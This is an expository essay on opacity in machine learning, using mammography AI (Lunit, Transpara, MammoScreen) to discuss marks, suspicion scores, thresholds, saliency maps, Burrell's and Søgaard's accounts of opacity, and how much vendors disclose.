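# Opacity in machine learning and what explanations can give a radiologist reading a mammogram

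## What a mammography AI shows a radiologist

A machine learning system is opaque to someone who receives its output but cannot tell how or why that output followed from the input. A customer whose loan application was rejected by a scoring program is usually in that position. So is a radiologist who reads mammograms with artificial intelligence (AI) software that marks a spot on the X-ray and gives it a number, but doesn't give the reasons a colleague would. Breast screening suits the study of opacity because the task is narrow and a biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows whether the mark was right.

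### The mammogram and its reading

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Screening programmes offer one to women without symptoms to find cancers early. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) describes the British programme, which invites women between 50 and 70 every three years. A radiographer takes two views of each breast, one from above (the craniocaudal, or CC, view) and one at a slant from the side (the mediolateral oblique, or MLO, view), giving four images in a standard examination. The second view helps because an X-ray shows the breast as a flat image, so strands of normal tissue that overlap in one view can look like a lump but often appear separate in the other. Some machines also perform digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT), which produces a stack of thin slices instead of a single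 flat picture.

Radiologists in many countries describe what they see using the vocabulary of BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. The American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) defines the main findings. A *mass* takes up space in three dimensions and has an outline that bulges outward at least in part. A mass with lines radiating from its margin is "spiculated". *Calcifications* are specks of calcium, and their shape and arrangement matter. Parallel tracks along a blood vessel are typically benign, while fine branching lines are suspicious. *Architectural distortion* means that the tissue is pulled out of its usual pattern, with no definite mass visible.

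An *asymmetry* is an area of glandular tissue in one breast that is not shaped like a mass. If it appears in only one of the two views, it is often a "summation artifact", a shadow of overlapping normal structures. A *focal* asymmetry appears in more than one view, and the College wants radiologists to treat it with suspicion when it is new or has become more conspicuous.

How well any of this shows depends on breast density, the proportion of glandular and fibrous tissue to fat. BI-RADS grades density from A (almost entirely fatty) to D (extremely dense). Dense tissue and most cancers both appear white on the image, so small masses may be hidden in grade C, and mammography detects fewer cancers in grade D.

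The radiologist then assigns an assessment category. Each final category, except the one for known cancers, has a stated likelihood of malignancy. Women in categories 1 (negative) and 2 (benign) return to routine screening. Category 3 covers findings with at most a 2% chance of cancer, which call for a repeat examination after six months or continued surveillance. Category 4 covers chances from 2% up to 95%, category 5 starts at 95%, and both lead to a biopsy. Category 6 is for cancers that a biopsy has already proven. Category 0, "incomplete", is for cases where the radiologist needs more images or the woman's earlier mammograms. Calling a screened woman back for further tests is known as *recall*. British mammogram readers use a different scale, from 1 (normal) to 5 (malignant), and recall women scored 3 or higher.

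Some countries require two people to read every screening mammogram, while others require only one. If two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, so British readers record where a suspicious area lies as well as how suspicious it is. Taib and colleagues remark that the location lets the arbitrators follow the first reader's "working out". An AI system can assist a radiologist or, according to *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables* from the information site DenseBreast-info, replace the second reader.

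### From images to marks

Much of the public information about commercial systems comes from summaries that manufacturers write for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes them when it clears a product for sale. The FDA (2024) summary for Transpara 2.1.0, a product of the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, has enough detail to outline how the system processes an examination.

The hospital sends the mammogram to the software as ordinary image files. Deep learning algorithms, which ScreenPoint trained on a large collection of past examinations, search the images for suspicious calcifications and soft-tissue lesions. An earlier version was trained on more than 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000 with biopsy-proven cancer (Lehnen, 2026). The software scores each candidate region from 1 to 100 and links regions in the two views that seem to correspond. It also gives the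 whole examination a score from 1 to 10 or a label of low, intermediate or elevated risk. The highest-scoring region determines the label, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *Transpara Breast AI*. The results then go to the radiologist's workstation.

At some point a threshold turns a graded score into a yes or a no, and someone has to choose where to set it. In ScreenPoint's own tests on two-dimensional mammograms, the software caught 97.4% of cancers (its *sensitivity*) when the threshold was set to leave 70% of cancer-free examinations unflagged (its *specificity*). At a specificity of 80% it caught 95.2% of cancers, and at 97% it caught 80.8%.

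Taib and colleagues tested Lunit INSIGHT MMG at several thresholds. The Korean company Lunit makes the software and funded the study. They ran it on 600 difficult cases from a British quality-assurance test and compared it with 1,258 human readers. With the threshold at Lunit's recommended score of 10 out of 100, the software flagged 282 of the 318 breasts with cancer. With the threshold at 4.5, which lowered its specificity to that of the average human reader, it flagged 293. The images and the model were the same in both cases, so whether a mark appears on the screen depends partly on the chosen threshold.

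The software may apply a separate threshold for displaying marks. MammoScreen, made by the French company Therapixel, scores examinations from 1 to 10. By default, it hides marks on examinations scoring 4 or less, so it may have found something in an image that shows no marks. The radiologist can display the hidden marks with a filter.

### What current products display

Products differ in what they show the radiologist. The table draws on the FDA (2026) summary for the current version of Lunit INSIGHT MMG, the FDA (2024) summary for Lunit's tomosynthesis product, the summary for MammoScreen 5 (cleared by the FDA in June 2026), and the Transpara document.

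| Product | On the image | Scores | Earlier examinations | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit INSIGHT MMG 1.1.10 | Heat map in colour, a single colour or greyscale | Abnormality score for each breast | Not mentioned | FDA |
| Lunit INSIGHT DBT 1.1 | Outline of each region, with lesion type and location | Score for each lesion and for the case | Not mentioned | FDA |
| Transpara 2.1.0 | Locations of calcification groups and soft-tissue regions | 1–100 for each region; 1–10 or three risk labels for the examination | Used if available | FDA |
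| MammoScreen 5 | Marks with lesion type, quadrant, depth and distance from the nipple | 1–10 for each finding, each breast and the examination | Optional | FDA |

The systems also differ in when the radiologist is supposed to consult them. Lunit intends physicians in the United States to view INSIGHT MMG's output only after finishing their own first reading. Transpara's users may consult it before, during or after their own reading.

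A *mark* is an outline or symbol that shows where a suspicious region is. A *suspicion score* is a number attached to a mark, a breast or an examination to rank it against others. On MammoScreen's scale, 1 to 4 means low suspicion, 5 and 6 indeterminate, and 7 to 10 high, according to the maker's guide, MammoScreen (2025).

The score is not a percentage chance of cancer, although manufacturers often describe it as reflecting the likelihood of cancer. In the British test, 282 of the 393 breasts that Lunit's software scored at 10 or above had cancer, or 72%. But more than a quarter of all the breasts in that test had cancer. Cancer is far rarer in ordinary screening, so the same cut-off would flag mostly healthy breasts there. Unlike the score, a BI-RADS category has a range of probabilities in its definition.

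A *saliency map* is a heat map of the image regions that some method estimates influenced the model's output. Unlike a mark, which is a claim about the breast, it is a claim about the model, though the two can look identical on a monitor. Lunit describes its heat map as a way of marking suspicious areas but does not explain in the FDA summary how the software computes it. A radiologist cannot tell from the colours whether the map shows where the detector places a lesion or which pixels raised the score.

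### A faint asymmetry with a high score

In an invented but ordinary case, a radiologist is reading the screening mammogram of a 58-year-old woman with heterogeneously dense breasts (grade C). She sees nothing alarming and is ready to send the woman back to routine screening. She then opens the AI output. The software has marked a faint asymmetry in the upper part of the left breast, on the MLO view only, and scored it 85 out of 100. She looks again and sees some whiteness there, of a kind she passes over many times a week.

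A radiologist cannot dismiss the AI's mark just because she sees nothing there. Taib and colleagues describe earlier Norwegian work on cancers that screening had missed and that were found between screening rounds. The AI had correctly marked 93 of them, and in 24 of those, a panel of four specialists looking back at the mammogram could find no sign of cancer. She also cannot recall every woman with a mark, because recall brings further imaging and sometimes a needle biopsy. A human colleague who had circled the same spot could answer a few of her questions about it.

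The radiologist would first ask what about the spot made the software flag it. MammoScreen would label the finding "mass/asymmetry", a single class for two kinds of finding that BI-RADS separates. That label narrows the answer a little, but she still wouldn't know whether the score rose because of the patch's density, its edge, a texture too fine for her to notice, or a difference from the right breast.

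She would also want to know whether the asymmetry is real. It appears in only one view, and according to the College's lexicon, such findings are frequently overlapping normal tissue. If a product links regions across views, a linked mark on the CC view would be evidence against an artefact. The absence of a link is harder to interpret, because a real cancer can also be visible in only one view.

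None of the four summaries says how often marks like this one turn out to be cancer in a screening population, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose that six in every 1,000 women screened have cancer. With ScreenPoint's figures, the "elevated" label would include about five of the six, along with some 30 of the 994 women without cancer, so roughly one flagged examination in seven would contain a cancer. At the most sensitive of the three settings, the software would flag nearly all six and about 298 others, or one cancer in every 52 flagged examinations. Both results depend on the assumed cancer rate, and ScreenPoint's test set mixed screening examinations with diagnostic ones. Both also pool every type of lesion. ScreenPoint's breakdown by lesion type includes 917 masses and only 52 asymmetries, so even the manufacturer has rather little evidence about marks of this kind.

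The radiologist's last question is whether the software took the woman's previous mammogram into account. If the same patch of white was there three years ago and has not changed, the radiologist will worry much less. The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS v2025 Manual* (2025) dropped the term "developing asymmetry" on the ground that descriptors should not include change over time, but it still treats a new focal asymmetry as suspicious. Some products can compare new mammograms with old ones. When Transpara had earlier examinations to use, its sensitivity at the "elevated" setting rose from 78.9% to 82.7% on two-dimensional mammograms. The software adjusts the suspicious regions based on the earlier images, but the outputs ScreenPoint lists do not include how much the comparison changed a given score. The radiologist may therefore know that her hospital's system can use old images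 without knowing what they contributed to the score of 85.

### Localisation, plausibility and faithfulness

The manufacturer could add a saliency map that highlights the faint asymmetry. Whether the map helps the radiologist depends on which of three properties it has.

*Localisation* is how closely a mark or map matches radiologists' outline of the lesion. It is the easiest to measure, and it can be wrong even when the software classifies the breast correctly. In one case from Taib and colleagues, a woman had a 17 mm area of architectural distortion that proved to be an invasive cancer, and 91% of the human readers detected it. The software marked the spot but scored it 7, below the recall threshold. It gave its highest score, 15, to an area behind the nipple that hardly any reader had marked. Counted by breast, this is a success, because the software recalled a breast with cancer. But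 a radiologist who trusted the higher-scoring mark might have sent the woman for a biopsy of the wrong area.

Such cases were rare. The software failed to mark 13 of 328 cancers, and requiring the correct location lowered its AUC only from 0.942 to 0.929. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen breast with cancer scores higher than one without. The same requirement lowered the human readers' AUC more, from 0.878 to 0.851. In Lunit's own tests of its newer version, the drop was larger, from 0.910 to 0.873 or 0.817, depending on how strictly the company measured location.

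*Plausibility* is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person. A glow over a patch that a radiologist can just about see as an asymmetry is plausible. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the explanation reflects what the model used, and a plausible map may lack it. The 85 could have come from a texture spread across the whole breast, while the procedure that draws the map highlighted the nearest dense patch. If a model had learned to rely on the lead letters that radiographers place at the edge of the image, a map that highlighted those letters would be faithful but look absurd.

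How well a map localises a cancer is not enough to judge whether the map shows what the model used. A map can highlight a cancer that the model barely used. Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* that tissue outside the lesion may contribute to a prediction, especially in models that estimate a woman's risk some years ahead, when there may be no lesion yet. Their systematic review found 14 studies of explanation methods for mammography that met its criteria. Five of them only checked by eye that the explanations looked reasonable, which tests plausibility alone.

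## Burrell's three forms of opacity

The radiologist looking at the faint asymmetry does not know why the software scored it 85. The maker may be keeping the inner workings secret, she may be unable to understand them if the maker shared them, or even the engineers who built the system may be unable to explain the score. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished these three forms of opacity in a 2016 article, *How the machine 'thinks'*, because each has its own cause and calls for its own remedy.

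Burrell defines opacity from the position of the person who receives a particular result, so a system can be opaque to one person and clear to another. Søgaard quotes this definition in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*.

### Secrecy, technical illiteracy and scale

*Opacity from secrecy* arises when a system's owner deliberately withholds how it works, for instance to keep competitors from copying it. *Opacity from technical illiteracy* arises because reading code and models is a specialist skill that most of the people affected lack. If a bank published its loan-scoring program, most rejected applicants would still not understand why they were rejected.

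*Opacity from scale* remains even when nothing is kept secret and everyone has the necessary technical skill. A machine learning system is trained by optimisation, in which a program gradually adjusts a very large number of internal values until the outputs fit the training examples. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* quotes Burrell, who describes a mismatch between optimisation over very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". A person can weigh only a handful of considerations at a time, while a network may combine millions of values. A radiologist also reasons with named features, such as a spiculated margin, but optimisation doesn't require the values inside a network to correspond to any of them.

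Particle physics offers a fairly clear case of opacity that neither secrecy nor a lack of technical skill explains. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register some 600 million collisions a second, and algorithms discard all but 100 of them. Creel reports that physicists there were considering deep learning for the sorting. Some of their colleagues called the change "a nightmare", because nobody could reconstruct why the new algorithms kept one collision and discarded another. The physicists were choosing software for their own experiment, so trade secrets were not the obstacle, and they were well trained in mathematics.

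People often mistake opacity from scale for technical illiteracy, because in both cases someone looks at a model and can't understand it. Asking an expert to read the model can distinguish the two. If the expert can then explain the model's output, the problem was illiteracy. With a large neural network, the expert can explain how the training worked and what arithmetic each layer performs, and can recompute the 85 exactly, but still can't say what about the asymmetry led to it.

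The code of a learning system can be short and clear enough for an expert to understand every line, but it only specifies how to adjust the internal values, which come from the data. Burrell grants that a learning algorithm can be simple enough for its logic to be almost fully comprehensible. She doubts that it would be much use, because she thinks useful models have some unavoidable complexity.

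### Matching the remedy to the cause

Burrell's remedies for secrecy are disclosure and audit. If an owner has a good reason to keep the code private, an independent auditor can examine it in confidence. An auditor can also learn a lot without the code by feeding the system chosen inputs and comparing the outputs. For example, an auditor could test whether a mammography model relies on the lead letters at the edge of the image by blanking them out and checking whether the scores change.

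The remedy for technical illiteracy is education. Not everyone needs to learn to read a model, as long as the others trust some of the people who can.

Neither remedy does much about scale. A law that forced every manufacturer to publish its models would leave the radiologist's expert exactly where she was, with all the numbers and no reasons. Here Burrell's options are to use simpler models or to keep machine learning out of some critical domains altogether. Both have a price. If useful models are unavoidably complex, a simpler one will often be less accurate, though how much less surely varies from task to task. And keeping the software out of breast screening would mean forgoing marks like those on the 24 Norwegian cancers that four specialists could not see even in hindsight. (Some would rather keep the complex model and ask for proof that it performs well.)

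### What an expert might fail to know

Before Burrell, philosophers of science were already discussing opacity in computer simulations. Beisbart (2021) traces their interest to Paul Humphreys, who argued in 2004 that the relation between a simulation's inputs and outputs is opaque, roughly because nobody can know the computational steps in between. Humphreys gave a general definition in 2009, which *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) applies to machine learning. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", roughly everything that matters to whether one should believe the result.

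Humphreys's definition sets a high standard by requiring knowledge of all the relevant elements, and Buijsman and Durán think machine learning models fall far short of it. A typical model has millions of weights (the internal values that training adjusts), too many for anyone to monitor during training or inspect afterwards. The definition does not separate Burrell's causes, because a trade secret, a lack of education and millions of weights all leave somebody ignorant of something relevant.

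Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill, and distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that a skilled person with full access might still lack. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

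A person can have any one of these forms of transparency without the others. Cosmologists knew which function they wanted from CLASS and CAMB, two standard software packages in their field, but they lacked structural transparency, and coding errors went unnoticed until a team ran the same model in both packages and compared the results. On a telescope carried by a high-altitude balloon, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this fault, because it occurs during a particular run.

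The division also exposes a weakness in Humphreys's account. He said that computations run too fast for people to follow, and suggested that one would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a person to examine each step. Creel answers that speed is irrelevant. Even a trivial calculation runs too fast to follow, but a programmer can understand it immediately afterwards from the code and logs.

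Given an image, the weights and enough time, someone could in principle work out the responses of all the neurons (the simple units that make up a network) and arrive at the network's classification. They still would not know why the network classifies such images correctly, or how much each neuron contributed, so they would lack functional transparency despite seeing every step. Tracing one case also reveals little about the rest, since a program may have a single path that is easy to follow, such as one that leads straight to an error message, among thousands that are not.

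F. J. Boge, another philosopher of science, divides opacity differently. According to Søgaard, Boge's *how-opacity* concerns how a network changes its behaviour in response to data, while *what-opacity* concerns what it has learned by the end of training. Boge holds that what-opacity does not reduce to how-opacity, and that only deep neural networks have it. The idea seems to be that the parts of a network lack assigned meanings. A physicist who writes an equation for a mass bouncing on a spring knows which symbol stands for friction before taking any measurements. Nobody assigns such a meaning to a weight in a network, before or after training.

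### Adding one property at a time

Søgaard asks which properties of deep neural networks make them opaque. An engineer who removes a property that doesn't cause opacity gains nothing. He defines two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how, in general, its training data led to its parameters (the weights and similar internal values).

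The two kinds correspond to two reasons a doctor might give for a diagnosis. One is that a patch on the X-ray looks like a tumour, and the other is that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer. Both definitions assume experts who can inspect the network, so they exclude opacity caused by secrecy or technical illiteracy.

Other writers have blamed five properties for opacity. The table gives Søgaard's verdict on whether each is sufficient to cause it.

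| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Graded values instead of yes-or-no ones | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Output not a plain weighted sum of inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Internal values without a defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Learning from small batches of data in a particular order | No | Yes, unless the order provably makes no difference |

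To test whether a property causes opacity, Søgaard adds it to a model that everyone agrees is transparent and asks whether the model has become opaque. He doesn't test by removing the property from an opaque network, because the network could stay opaque if a second property also contributes. Similarly, shortening the sentences in a book won't make it easy to read if the topic is also hard.

A *decision tree*, a flowchart of questions, is such a model. Suppose a tree uses two questions to decide whether to recall a woman. The first is whether the finding appears in both views. If it does, the second is whether the finding is new since her last mammogram. The tree recalls her only if both answers are yes. This would be a poor screening policy, but anyone can see what the tree does.

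If the tree's first question were whether the finding is longer than 8.5 millimetres, the tree would handle a continuous quantity and be as clear as before. Søgaard makes this point with a tree that uses height and age. He also cites Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that combines the evidence from each input as though the inputs were independent. It calculates with probabilities, which are continuous, yet researchers generally regard small versions of it as transparent. Continuity alone therefore doesn't make a model opaque, and converting a network's values to zeros and ones will not make it readable.

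If the tree of yes-or-no questions grows to a million nodes, each question is still as plain as the first two. But nobody could keep the nested conditions in mind, or say in general which findings lead to a recall. Only the tree's size has changed, so size is sufficient for inference-opacity.

If the million-node tree is balanced, it can classify any one finding with only about 19 questions, which a radiologist could read in a minute or two. The tree would then be opaque in general but reasonably clear about her patient. Søgaard's definition includes the words "in general", so his conclusion still holds, but Burrell's definition is about a particular classification, as is the radiologist's question.

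A large model's individual outputs are harder to explain when each one depends on a great many factors. Søgaard gives the example of a Naive Bayes model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. In a 50-word review it might find four positive words and two negative ones, and "these four outweigh those two" is a crude but fair explanation. In a 100-word review the count might be eight against four. As reviews get longer, the list of words that matter becomes too long for anyone to hold in short-term memory. Some problems can be solved using only a few factors, but many can't. A network's score is probably more like the verdict on a very long review than like the 19 questions.

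Søgaard treats nonlinearity similarly. Decision trees are already nonlinear, and small ones are transparent. He also chains together two functions of the type called ReLU, the most common nonlinear component of neural networks. The first replaces *x* with 3*x* + 4 if *x* is above 30, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The second multiplies the result by 4 and adds 3 if the result is above 15, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. It is easy to work out by hand that the pair leaves inputs up to 15 unchanged, turns those between 15 and 30 into 4*x* + 3, and turns those above 30 into 12*x* + 19. A chain of a thousand such functions would be too long to work out by hand, but he attributes that to size.

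He gives the same reply about instrumentality. Physicists treat mass as a single quantity when they calculate momentum, although it equals volume times density. A small decision tree that used mass as a variable would still be readable. If an internal value depends on thousands of inputs, perhaps no one can understand what it means, but he again attributes this to the number of inputs.

Training-opacity arises because networks learn from small batches of examples, and the result can depend on the order in which the batches arrive. Søgaard argues that even a network with two parameters is training-opaque, because thousands or millions of examples have adjusted each parameter in an order that nobody recorded. How a network got its parameter values doesn't affect its inference-opacity. Networks start from random values, so there is a minute chance that an untrained network already has the exact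 values that training would have produced. That untrained network would be as hard to understand as the trained one. Learning in batches also doesn't always cause training-opacity. ID5R, a method for building decision trees, takes in its examples gradually but is guaranteed to produce the same tree whatever their order.

To the objection that the properties cause opacity in combination, Søgaard replies that other methods, such as online random forests (collections of decision trees that learn as data arrive), are also large, instrumental and incremental, and that small versions of them are easy to read. His "bold empirical hypothesis" is that no small model is inference-opaque, but he admits that he has no proof that size is the only source of this opacity.

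The argument for size is persuasive, but Søgaard did not measure how well readers understood the models. To decide whether a modified model was "still transparent", he relied on his own judgement and on what other researchers customarily say about that type of model. This hardly matters for a tree with a million nodes. It matters more for instrumentality, where intuitions differ and Boge's is the opposite of Søgaard's.

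### Shrinking the model

If size is the trouble, the remedy is a smaller model that behaves like the large one. Søgaard compares this to summarising a book. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave things out, and a half-page summary has to leave out more. The shorter the summary, the easier it is to take in and the greater the risk that it misstates the original. He expresses the trade-off as a quantity to minimise:

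Σᵢ ℓ(*aᵢ*, *oᵢ*) + λ‖θ‖₀

Here *oᵢ* is the original network's output for example *i*, *aᵢ* is the small model's output for the same example, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. The sum is the small model's total disagreement with the original. The term ‖θ‖₀ counts the small model's non-zero parameters, and λ sets the weight given to each one. If λ is zero, the best summary is a copy of the network, which is perfectly faithful but no easier to read. A very large λ produces a nearly empty model that anyone can read but that gets most cases wrong. The mathematics does not determine which value in between to use, so someone has to choose it.

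Even a heavily pruned network can be too large for a person to follow. Some pruning methods remove 19 of every 20 parameters with only a small drop in performance, but a network that began with a million would still have 50,000. Saliency maps simplify the network much more. Søgaard regards them as very small linear models with one feature for each unit of the input, and he cites research that found these approximations unreliable.

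Matching a network's outputs is also a limited kind of faithfulness. Two models can arrive at the same scores in different ways, at least on the examples tested, so a small model that matches the network's answers may not reveal what the network used to reach them.

A parameter count also fails to capture the vocabulary half of Burrell's mismatch. Imagine a tree that tests only whether texture measure 17 is above 0.3 and whether texture measure 42 is below 1.1. It is as small as the first tree, and an expert can say exactly why it gave its answer, so by Søgaard's definition it is not inference-opaque. Yet the radiologist would learn very little from it. Søgaard could reply that the measures are obscure because each one combines a great many pixels, so the problem is still size. That reply is fair when the measures are complicated, but less convincing when a measure is a short formula that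 corresponds to nothing radiologists look for.

Training-opacity is harder to reduce. Søgaard likens reducing it to explaining how someone became who they are, which would take a complete record of the person's past. Developers could in principle keep such a record for a network, but it would have to cover every update to every parameter and would itself need summarising.

### Whether scale is a problem only for machine learning

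Burrell links the opacity caused by scale to high-dimensional optimisation, which she treats as characteristic of machine learning. But a decision tree with a million nodes would be just as unreadable if people had written it by hand. Søgaard concludes that nothing about the opacity of deep neural networks is unique to them.

Climate models, for example, can be opaque even to the people who wrote them. Scientists assemble these programs from many smaller models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. To keep the combined program running, programmers add what Creel, following earlier philosophers, calls kludges, which are local fixes that work but have no theoretical justification. These accumulate over the years until it can be very hard to tell which part is responsible for a good or bad prediction.

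Boge and Grünke go further in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*. They examined simulations and machine learning in high energy physics and argued that every kind of opacity they identified is continuous with opacity in science done without computers. Boge's later claim that only deep networks have what-opacity is in tension with this argument. But he and Grünke had already found that opacity in simulations and in machine learning differs considerably in origin, and that scientists have to overcome it in different ways.

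That difference is probably the part of Burrell's claim worth keeping. A diagram of a large simulation's components and their connections helps because somebody gave each component a job. Creel points out that a similar diagram of a deep network would not be enough, because its units are tiny, simple and extremely numerous. A climate scientist puzzled by a module can look up what it was for or ask whoever wrote it, but no one can do that for a weight. Both systems are large, but the usual ways of coping with size work much less well on a trained network.

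Søgaard extends the comparison to people and considers networks less opaque than doctors. He imagines Mary, a doctor who by coincidence has only seen sleep apnoea in patients with bushy eyebrows. She diagnoses it in Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, and Eric suspects that they influenced her. Mary may not know whether they did, because people can be wrong about their own reasons, whereas one could print out every calculation in a network.

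This is an advantage for an auditor, because she can rerun a network on altered images as often as she likes, which nobody can do with Mary. It helps the radiologist less, because the network is too large for the printout to be readable. The example is still a reason not to treat a colleague's explanation as a perfect standard. A second reader who circled the asymmetry could give reasons in a radiologist's terms, but they might not be the reasons he circled it.

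### One problem or several

Opacity has many definitions, and Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, doubts that people who worry about it always have the same set of problems in mind. Some treat it as a property of the system, and others as the situation of the person trying to understand it. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, finds two problems, one about checking a model against the world from outside and one about the inferences it makes inside. Sullivan argues that both become more demanding as the risk of acting on a wrong conclusion grows.

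Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, compares answering this question to making a medical diagnosis. The symptoms are the difficulties scientists report with machine learning, such as being unable to predict a model's outputs accurately. The proposed diagnosis is opacity in Humphreys's sense, meaning ignorance of relevant elements of the process. Beisbart finds that this diagnosis applies to some forms of machine learning and partly explains the symptoms. The symptoms also arise partly because researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of their models. "Opacity" can then refer to all the difficulties, or only to the single problem that does most to explain them.

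Using "opacity" as an umbrella term suits the radiologist better, because her questions about the score of 85 have different kinds of answer. The maker could display on the screen whether the software took the previous mammogram into account in that run. To learn what about the asymmetry raised the score, she would need a description less detailed than the individual weights but more detailed than the final number, in words she could check against the image, and the engineers may not have one.

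## What vendors withhold and what clinicians are not taught

Perhaps nobody can tell the radiologist what about the faint asymmetry led to its score of 85. But the manufacturer knows which mammograms it used for training, how it chose the threshold and what it changed in the last update, and the hospital that bought the software often doesn't. The radiologist may also not have been taught how to use such information. These two gaps are examples in breast imaging of Burrell's secrecy and technical illiteracy.

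### What a hospital can find out about a product

A careful buyer would start with the training data, because software can do worse on types of patients or machines missing from that data. Some vendors have disclosed a good deal. *Mammographically occult breast cancers detected with AI-based diagnosis supporting software* reports that Lunit trained INSIGHT MMG on 170,230 mammograms, 36,468 of them from breast cancer cases, and lists the three countries they came from, the years and the makers of the X-ray machines. For Transpara 1.7, *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* gives only "over 1 million mammograms from established test sets". Lehnen gave more than 200,000 for a version that also came before 2.1. The collection may have grown, or the two papers may have counted differently.

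Nobody had published details of the images used for iCAD's ProFound AI, so Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, had to rely on an iCAD executive. The executive described around 6 million images from over 100 sites, mostly taken on Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

The buyer would also ask about the *reference standard*, the evidence the developers used to decide which training images showed cancer. If they relied only on radiologists' reports, a breast with a cancer that the radiologist missed would be labeled healthy. The developers of Vara, a German system, took their labels from reports, annotations and biopsies, and confirmed the normal labels with later screening results, according to Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography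 screening*.

Journal articles can also explain a threshold. Lunit's recommended score of 10 is the cut-off that caught 90% of cancers in the data its developers used for tuning. The FDA summary left open what the heat map's colours represent, so a radiologist would have to find a research paper to learn this. According to the paper that gives the 90% figure, the heat map in the version studied displays a malignancy score for each pixel, and the score for the image is the highest of them. The colours are therefore part of the detector's own output rather than a later estimate of what influenced it.

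A published threshold may still be wrong for a particular hospital. Blum and colleagues ran ProFound AI, which scores each examination from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three models of X-ray machine. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 23 for all the machines together, but it varied widely from one model of machine to another. The cancers in the table are those that the programme's radiologists had found at screening.

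| Machine | Median score, all examinations | Median score, cancers | Best threshold | Cancers flagged at 23 | Cancers flagged at the machine's own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Mammomat Inspiration | 10 | 75 | 37 | 60 of 62 | 58 of 62 |
| GE Senographe Pristina | 8 | 74 | 30 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Philips MicroDose L50 | 3 | 28 | 16 | 21 of 33 | 25 of 33 |

A score of 28 was typical for a cancer on the Philips machine but would have been below the best threshold on the Siemens machine. The vendor had licensed the software for all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists initially knew that the scores differed.

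The executive's list did not mention Philips, and Blum and colleagues suspect that the software was trained on too few Philips images, though they also consider differences in how the machines process an image. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 33 cancers on the Philips machine and the thresholds were tested on the same examinations used to set them. The difference in scores between machines is much better supported, because it appears across thousands of examinations and remained after adjusting for age and breast density.

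Google's mammography system had a similar problem in Britain. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports no systematic disparities between demographic groups in a test on 115,973 past mammograms. But when the researchers connected the system to live screening at 12 sites, the incoming data differed enough that they had to reset the threshold. Even complete vendor documents could hardly have replaced that trial on local images.

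### What changes with an update

The meaning of a score can also change when the vendor replaces the software. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Version 2.1 was better overall. It gave the top score of 10 to 689 of the 737 screen-detected cancers, compared with 642 for version 1.7. But 11 cancers that scored 10 under version 1.7 scored lower under 2.1, including three that both radiologists had found at least moderately suspicious.

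The study also covered 200 cancers found between screening rounds. The old version gave 90 of them the top score of 10 and the new version gave it to 89, but 23 cancers had gained that score and 24 had lost it. ScreenPoint told the researchers that it had changed the algorithm's architecture, added data from more hospitals and machines, and sampled the data differently. None of that explains why a particular cancer's score dropped, and the researchers found nothing obvious in the tumours to explain the improvement either.

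A radiologist who has learned over a year what a score of 9 usually means may have to learn it again after an update. *Is a score enough?* asks whether she would know about the update. Telling her would be easy. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* describes a product that records its version number in the report it generates for each mammogram. The reports from four American centres came from three versions of the product.

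### How much vendors make public

These examples come from products that researchers happened to study. Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, looked at the market more systematically. They gathered what vendors had made public about the 14 radiology products on sale in Europe in class IIb, a medium-to-high risk category of medical device. They then scored the documents on 55 questions about topics such as intended use, training data, consent, test results and known limits. A full answer earned one point and a partial answer half a point.

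The 14 products scored between 6.4% and 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Seven had no public information about their training data. Only five had any results by demographic group. No vendor reported how it monitored its product for bias or how an outsider could audit the product.

Two of the products, Vara and Transpara, read mammograms. Vara had the highest score of all the products. Its developers had broken down results by screening site, machine maker and breast density, but not by ethnicity. Transpara had nine open-access papers, more than any other product. They listed the countries its training images came from, but not the kinds of clinic. Transpara's vendor, ScreenPoint, had acknowledged that Western populations were over-represented in training and that this might explain weaker results in an Asian setting. ScreenPoint was the only vendor to have published a localisation test, which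 checks whether the software's explanations point to the right place.

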